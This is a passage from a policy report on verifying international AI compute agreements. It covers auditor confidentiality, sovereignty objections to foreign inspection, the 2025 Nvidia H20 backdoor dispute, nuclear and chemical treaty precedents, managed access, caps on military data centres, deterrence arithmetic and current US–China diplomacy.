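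In February METR (2026) described how it guards clients' secrets. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may see its outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename, even among themselves. New staff practise answering awkward questions, because saying that METR has no access to one model can reveal that it has access to another. METR's policy also warns staff about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge.

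METR's security controls contributed to a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an outside accountant examines the design of the controls at a single point in time. For a Type II report, the accountant would also test whether the controls worked over several months. Developers could reasonably demand a Type II report before sharing their most valuable records.

A compute auditor can reduce the risk to commercial secrets by taking away less of the developer's information. To check a FLOP total or the share of compute used for research, it needs chip-hours, job labels and perhaps a sample of code, but it doesn't need to copy the model weights. It can read the code on the developer's machines and take away only its notes and the totals.

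Information that auditors remember is harder to control. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an auditor based there could examine one developer's training methods in October and work for another in January. The first developer could sue if the auditor used its secrets, but would struggle to prove that a suggestion to try one experiment and skip another came from something the auditor read during the audit.

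## National sovereignty: audits across borders

States treat access by foreign inspectors as a question of sovereignty, their right to decide what happens on their own territory. Companies would settle such access by contract, because they can sue an auditor they suspect of stealing their secrets. A government usually has no court to turn to if a foreign inspector does this, and the inspector may report to a rival's intelligence service.

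How strongly a state objects to an audit depends on who is checking whom. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verification that writers on AI often conflate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects individual countries to confirm that their civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Under arms-control treaties, rivals check each other's compliance with negotiated limits. Panda argues that political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical ones, and expects the same for AI.

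### Four objections and who holds them

The oldest objection is to foreign inspectors on national territory. The Soviet Union raised it for most of the Cold War, and in 1955 Khrushchev dismissed an American offer of mutual surveillance flights as a spying scheme. The United States has raised it too, and when Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing inspectors alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, where they could question employees and examine the machines. Such inspections would expose the host more than any hardware scheme would.

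Countries that depend on imported technology worry more about foreign control of chips and cloud services. Remote checks raise this concern, even though they avoid the dispute over inspectors. China raised this objection against Nvidia, and many Europeans share it. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without France's consent.

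Armed forces object to audits that would expose military work. The United States and China have the most such work to conceal, but smaller powers object too. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

States with few chips object to unequal burdens. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes barring countries without internationally certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips. A country that has never trained a leading model would then have to accept outside certification to buy hardware, while a country that makes its own chips could ignore the import ban. Belfield's model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. India has always refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory.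 In July, the UN Secretary-General said in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI alone (UN News, *Guterres*, 2026).

China has far more chips than most countries but objects on similar grounds. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place.

### China's complaint about Nvidia's H20

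On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its owner's control.

As evidence, the regulator's notice cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and American experts who had supposedly revealed that tracking and remote shutdown were mature technologies (translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*). Representative Bill Foster had proposed such a tracking law that May, according to Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025). The notice therefore shows that China feared what Washington might require, but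 not that the H20 contained anything hidden.

Nvidia denied the charge and argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips should never have such features. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, compared such features to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the American government. In 1994 a researcher showed that users could defeat the access feature, and the government later abandoned the project.

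Trade probably had a lot to do with the complaint, because a government that wanted to build up its own chip industry had good reason to cast doubt on a foreign one. Chen notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came two weeks after the Trump administration reversed its ban on H20 exports and days after trade talks in Stockholm. In August, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia told suppliers to stop work on it. By November, Beijing had told data centres built with state money to use Chinese chips.

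Later events gave the complaint more substance. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in the packaging and servers of some AI server shipments, but not in Nvidia's chips. In December Nvidia revealed optional software that could report a chip's location, and a year later it announced that foreign cloud companies renting out its chips must use its location tool. None of these measures is a kill switch, and a chip that signs a random number to prove its location does not give anyone the power to turn it off.

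The harder problem is that a firmware update could add a kill switch to an H20 that doesn't have one today. Nvidia controls the signatures its chips require before they run new firmware, so it could add one by choice or because an American law required it. A buyer can't rule this out by inspecting the chip on delivery. One remedy would be a chip that accepts new firmware only with two signatures, one from the maker and one from a body the buyer's government trusts. The buyer's government could then delay urgent security fixes, but it would have more than Nvidia's promise that no update will add a kill switch.

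### A data centre in Abu Dhabi under American conditions

The United States already sets conditions for data centres in other countries, because their owners want American chips. The best-known example is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, a planned one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to import the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. If each chip is counted as a single GPU, it has about 2.5 times an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so 35,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days at 40% utilisation.

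Even before that, G42 had made concessions for American technology. In 2023 its chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware to satisfy American partners.

An export licence gives an auditor advance consent and a ready penalty, both of which are hard to get through a treaty. If G42 broke the conditions, Washington could refuse the next shipment, and it wouldn't have to let Emirati officials into American data centres in return. But the penalty works only while the host wants more chips and has no good alternative supplier, and it doesn't stop chips already delivered from working.

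Evidence about the site is also split among several parties. The UAE controls the building and its power supply, the US government knows how many chips it licensed, and the operator knows what the chips are used for. Under the accounting rule described earlier, OpenAI's total should include the GPU-hours it uses in Abu Dhabi. A Californian regulator could ask OpenAI for that figure but could not send an inspector without Emirati consent.

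An agreement between the United States and China would also need the host country's consent, since China would want to know that no American company was training a forbidden model in the Gulf. The host might refuse because it did not want foreigners mapping the site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

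### Three inspections or seven

Arms controllers have argued about foreign inspectors since the 1950s, most famously over how many inspections to allow. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty that the two sides signed that August left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

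Daley points out that no technical expert had calculated either number. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government would accept. Simple arithmetic suggests that how the sites were chosen mattered more than the number of inspections. Suppose seismographs picked up 50 ambiguous tremors a year, one of which was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. If other evidence cut the list to ten suspects, the chances would rise to 30% and 70%. For compute, chip records and power readings could narrow the list of suspect sites in the same way, so the right to choose which sites to inspect is worth more than a few extra visits.

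Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground nuclear explosion, and inspectors can drill for its radioactive debris months later. A training run leaves no such physical evidence, and its operator can delete the files in minutes. Inspectors would arrive too late unless the operator had already committed to its records.

A later nuclear test treaty is a closer analogy for a FLOP threshold. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. They quarrelled for years over whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, partly because the rock under the Soviet test site carried shock waves differently from the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site in the Joint Verification Experiment, and the treaty entered into force two years later. Rival states could calibrate their compute measurements in a similar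 way. Each would train the same published model in its own data centre while the other's engineers took readings. No secrets would be at stake, and both sides would learn how far apart their FLOP estimates were before they had to argue about a real violation.

### Managed access

Negotiators later made progress by setting rules for what inspectors may see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's executive council can stop the visit. However, the state may use "managed access", which lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present. If it shields something, it must make every reasonable effort to show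 in another way that what it shields is not part of a violation.

This principle suits data centres well, because a host could cover screens and customers' names while inspectors counted chips and compared meter readings with earlier reports. Some of the convention's details would undermine the inspection, though. The host may log off its computers, which protects a chemical company's formulas but in a data centre would hide what the inspectors came to see. The host also has up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. Traces of nerve agent may survive a clean-up of that length, but a host could erase the evidence of a forbidden computing job within hours.

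No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. A compute agreement should therefore rely mainly on random visits, which don't require one state to accuse another.

The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement, in 1997, after the discovery that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite regular inspections. Under the protocol, inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. The state can arrange managed access to protect commercial secrets, but this must not stop inspectors from confirming that there is no undeclared nuclear material. Two hours' notice would also be short enough for a chip count, because nobody can unplug and remove 10,000 GPUs in that time.

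Nuclear inspectors have two advantages that compute inspectors would lack. They can detect traces of enriched uranium on a cloth wiped across a surface. They also work with fairly stable thresholds, such as the eight kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The amount of compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve, so a compute treaty would need a way to revise its thresholds without a new ratification each time.

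The Additional Protocol also depends on continued consent. Iran stopped applying it in 2021, and the United States accepted it but excluded activities of direct national-security significance.

### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspicious sites. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator said the measures would put national security and confidential business information at risk and do little to verify compliance. American drug companies had long opposed the routine visits. The negotiations then collapsed.

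The politics would be almost the same for AI. Most leading AI developers are private American companies, and the US government would listen to their fears about trade secrets as it listened to the drug industry's. An audit method would also have to answer both American objections together, because one that protected secrets but proved little would still fail.

Compute is much easier to verify than biology. A laboratory can grow a dangerous organism from a tiny sample in ordinary equipment and destroy it the same day. AI chips can't be grown from a sample, and a threshold-sized run occupies thousands of them for weeks or months. Biological inspectors may also need a sample that contains a company's valuable strain, while compute inspectors often need only a signed total or a hash.

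### Consent and reciprocal access

A treaty has to settle in advance which visits a state can refuse. A state that can refuse any visit will refuse the ones that matter, but few parliaments will ratify a treaty that lets their state refuse none and shield nothing. The Chemical Weapons Convention seems to offer the best available model. States consent to inspections once, when they join, and can shield sensitive information during a visit under rules known as managed access. Negotiators would still have to watch for exemptions in national law, such as the American president's power to turn inspectors away.

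Equal numbers of visits may not give equal scrutiny. If each side can visit ten different sites a year, inspectors will see a fifth of the sites in a country with 50 and a twentieth in a country with 200. Giving every chip the same chance of inspection would solve this, but it would send more inspectors to the country with more chips. The United States would probably have to accept more visits than it made, which would be hard to defend in the Senate.

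The inspecting side also has secrets to protect. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who sees the test beforehand can train the model to pass it. Harack suggests running such tests in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Its location would raise another sovereignty question, because the host country could seize the building.

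### A rule for military data centres

An unlimited exemption for military sites would make a training limit meaningless. A state that moved 500,000 H100s onto military bases could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under six days. If the exemption covered only 8,000 H100s, the same run would take a year, and the other side could decide whether to accept that risk.

Inspectors could enforce such a cap without entering the base. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Guards from both sides could count the AI chips passing through the gate of a military data centre without learning anything about the work inside. They would miss chips that arrived before the count began, so the cap would be only as reliable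 as the national inventory. They would also learn something about the country's military strength from the number of chips. A state that did not want to reveal the number could declare a maximum and let inspectors confirm that it had not exceeded it.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes the more ambitious idea of tracking how much compute each country uses for military AI. This would reveal far more about military priorities than a count at the gate, so armed forces are unlikely to accept it as a first step.

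Some military work is done outside military sites. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and an inspector checking a commercial training run might pass a hall where a defence contractor's jobs are running. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. In shared buildings, the armed forces could move their work into separate halls with their own power meters, and those halls would count towards the military cap.

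### Fault or cheating

Honest states will also produce suspicious records, because meters fail, staff mislabel jobs, and chips sometimes make silent errors. A state will soon wreck the agreement if it treats every mismatch as cheating, but it will miss real violations if it accepts every excuse.

Past practice was too slow for compute. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in a place where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty appeared to forbid it. Moscow insisted that the radar was for tracking satellites, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The report's example training run takes 60 days. A workable procedure would need deadlines along these lines:

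1. Within a day, the inspected state preserves the records and leaves the suspect equipment untouched.
2. Within three days, it explains the mismatch.
3. Engineers from both sides repeat the measurement with different equipment.
4. If they still disagree, inspectors get managed access to the machines concerned.
5. If nobody has explained the gap after 30 days, the missing GPU-hours count against the state's allowance.

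The last step lets the parties settle small gaps without anyone confessing or making an accusation. A gap large enough to hide a forbidden run would have to go to political leaders well before day 30.

Repeating the measurement with different equipment is more useful than arguing about the result. Suppose 2% of sites are cheating, and a check flags 90% of cheating sites and 5% of honest ones. If a site fails the check, there is a 27% chance that it is cheating. If it also fails a second, independent check with the same error rates, the chance rises to 87%. A second reading from the same faulty meter would add little, because the fault would affect both readings.

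A company may also have cheated without its government's knowledge, and the other state will rarely be able to tell whether the government knew. The simplest rule is to hold the government responsible for everything on its territory but to reduce the penalty if it reports the violation itself. Governments would then have a reason to audit their own companies properly.

### When the risk of detection deters

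No procedure will catch every violation, but it may not have to. A state that wants to stay undetected should be deterred if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a secret training run is worth $50 billion to a state, and the penalty if it is caught, perhaps a loss of trade, would cost it $200 billion. To deter the state, the chance of detection has to exceed 25%. If each check has a 5% chance of exposing the run, six independent checks are enough, because 1 − 0.95^6 is about 26%.

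This version assumes that the cheater keeps what it gained. If the other side discovers the run in time to stop it, the gain is lost as well, and the condition becomes

chance of detection > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

The table keeps the $200 billion penalty and gives the required chance of detection, with the number of 5% checks in brackets.

| Gain from cheating | Cheater keeps the gain | Discovery stops the run in time |
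|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 25% (6) | 20% (5) |
| $100 billion | 50% (14) | 33% (8) |
| $1 trillion | Impossible | 83% (35) |
| $5 trillion | Impossible | 96% (64) |

A weekly check would take place about eight times during a 60-day run, giving a 34% chance of discovery in total. That is enough to deter a cheater in the top two rows if discovery stops the run, but far too little in the others. To deter a cheater who stands to gain $5 trillion, each of the eight checks would need about a one-in-three chance of success. Modest random checks can therefore protect an agreement when a secret run brings a temporary advantage. But if leaders believe that the first country to build a superior AI will dominate the world, the checks have to be nearly certain to discover a secret run before it finishes.

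The other figures in the formula are just as uncertain. A penalty deters only if the victim would impose it, and a victim might hesitate because the evidence is ambiguous or because sanctions would hurt its own economy. If the cheater expects to be punished only half the times it is caught, the required chance of detection in the first example doubles from 25% to 50%. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they punish states that comply. If an honest state would face the same penalty 10% of the time, the required chance of detection rises from 25% to 35%.

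Both powers have penalties available. The United States could tighten its export controls on advanced chips, and China showed in 2025 that it could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which Western manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. But the formula does not cover a state that no longer cares about being caught. If a government expels the inspectors and trains models without hiding it, an agreement can provide only warning.

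### How soon states could verify an agreement

Harack and colleagues are among the optimists. They conclude that states could verify many AI agreements today, even on pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can train across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. Their ratings vary widely by type of agreement:

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
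|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A limit on training or research belongs in the third row, so the claim about "many agreements" does not cover it yet. Such a limit would require special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified facility for private checks. Like Petrie and Aarne, Harack would start with confidential computing for commercial models, but doubts that today's versions could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

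Daley doubts that better technology will settle the matter. A stronger AI system can find more violations in the same records, but it can also infer more military and commercial secrets from them, so the inspected state will want to hand over less. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use the resulting doubt to demand stricter checks. Daley also thinks that a country expecting a lasting lead has no reason to join even a scheme that only warns of large runs. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, are more hopeful and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries.

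*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 blog post by David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, argues that because the technical tools are not ready, a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on. It is far easier to verify that a data centre is idle than that it is serving customers without training models, so the readiness of the tools affects how much data-centre use an agreement would sacrifice more than whether an agreement is possible.

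The optimists' timetable is technically plausible, since most of the parts exist in some form. But "five years of serious effort" means five years in which rival governments pay for the work and let each other examine the hardware, and they have not yet begun on anything like that scale. A group of researchers that includes Chinese and American scholars has begun joint work. Its paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It says that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, and engagement with the authorities.

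### Where governments stand

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to let the other inspect its compute. In September 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The same week, President Trump promised the General Assembly an AI system to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention, but that system would check laboratories rather than AI developers. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back.

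The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. After their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, China listed a dialogue on AI among the formal results, but the US at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the discussion left out export controls on chips, the subject most closely related to compute audits.

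Six days later the two sides announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. Xinhua's brief announcement, *Urgent* (2026), does not mention verification. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In November Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

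At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). At the same summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of GPUs (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Such pools could ease the objection about unequal burdens, because a country that accepted audits would get computing power in return. A jointly owned pool would also be a good place to try out the audits, since its members would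 need to see how the chips were used anyway.

Washington appears to prefer self-regulation. In September Trump gathered leading AI executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on it, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The American–Chinese incident channel might still carry the first exchange of compute figures. Each government could use it to announce large training runs in advance, as nuclear powers notify each other of missile launches. The other side could not verify these notices at first, but it could compare them with its own satellite images and intelligence reports, and neither country would have to let in an inspector.
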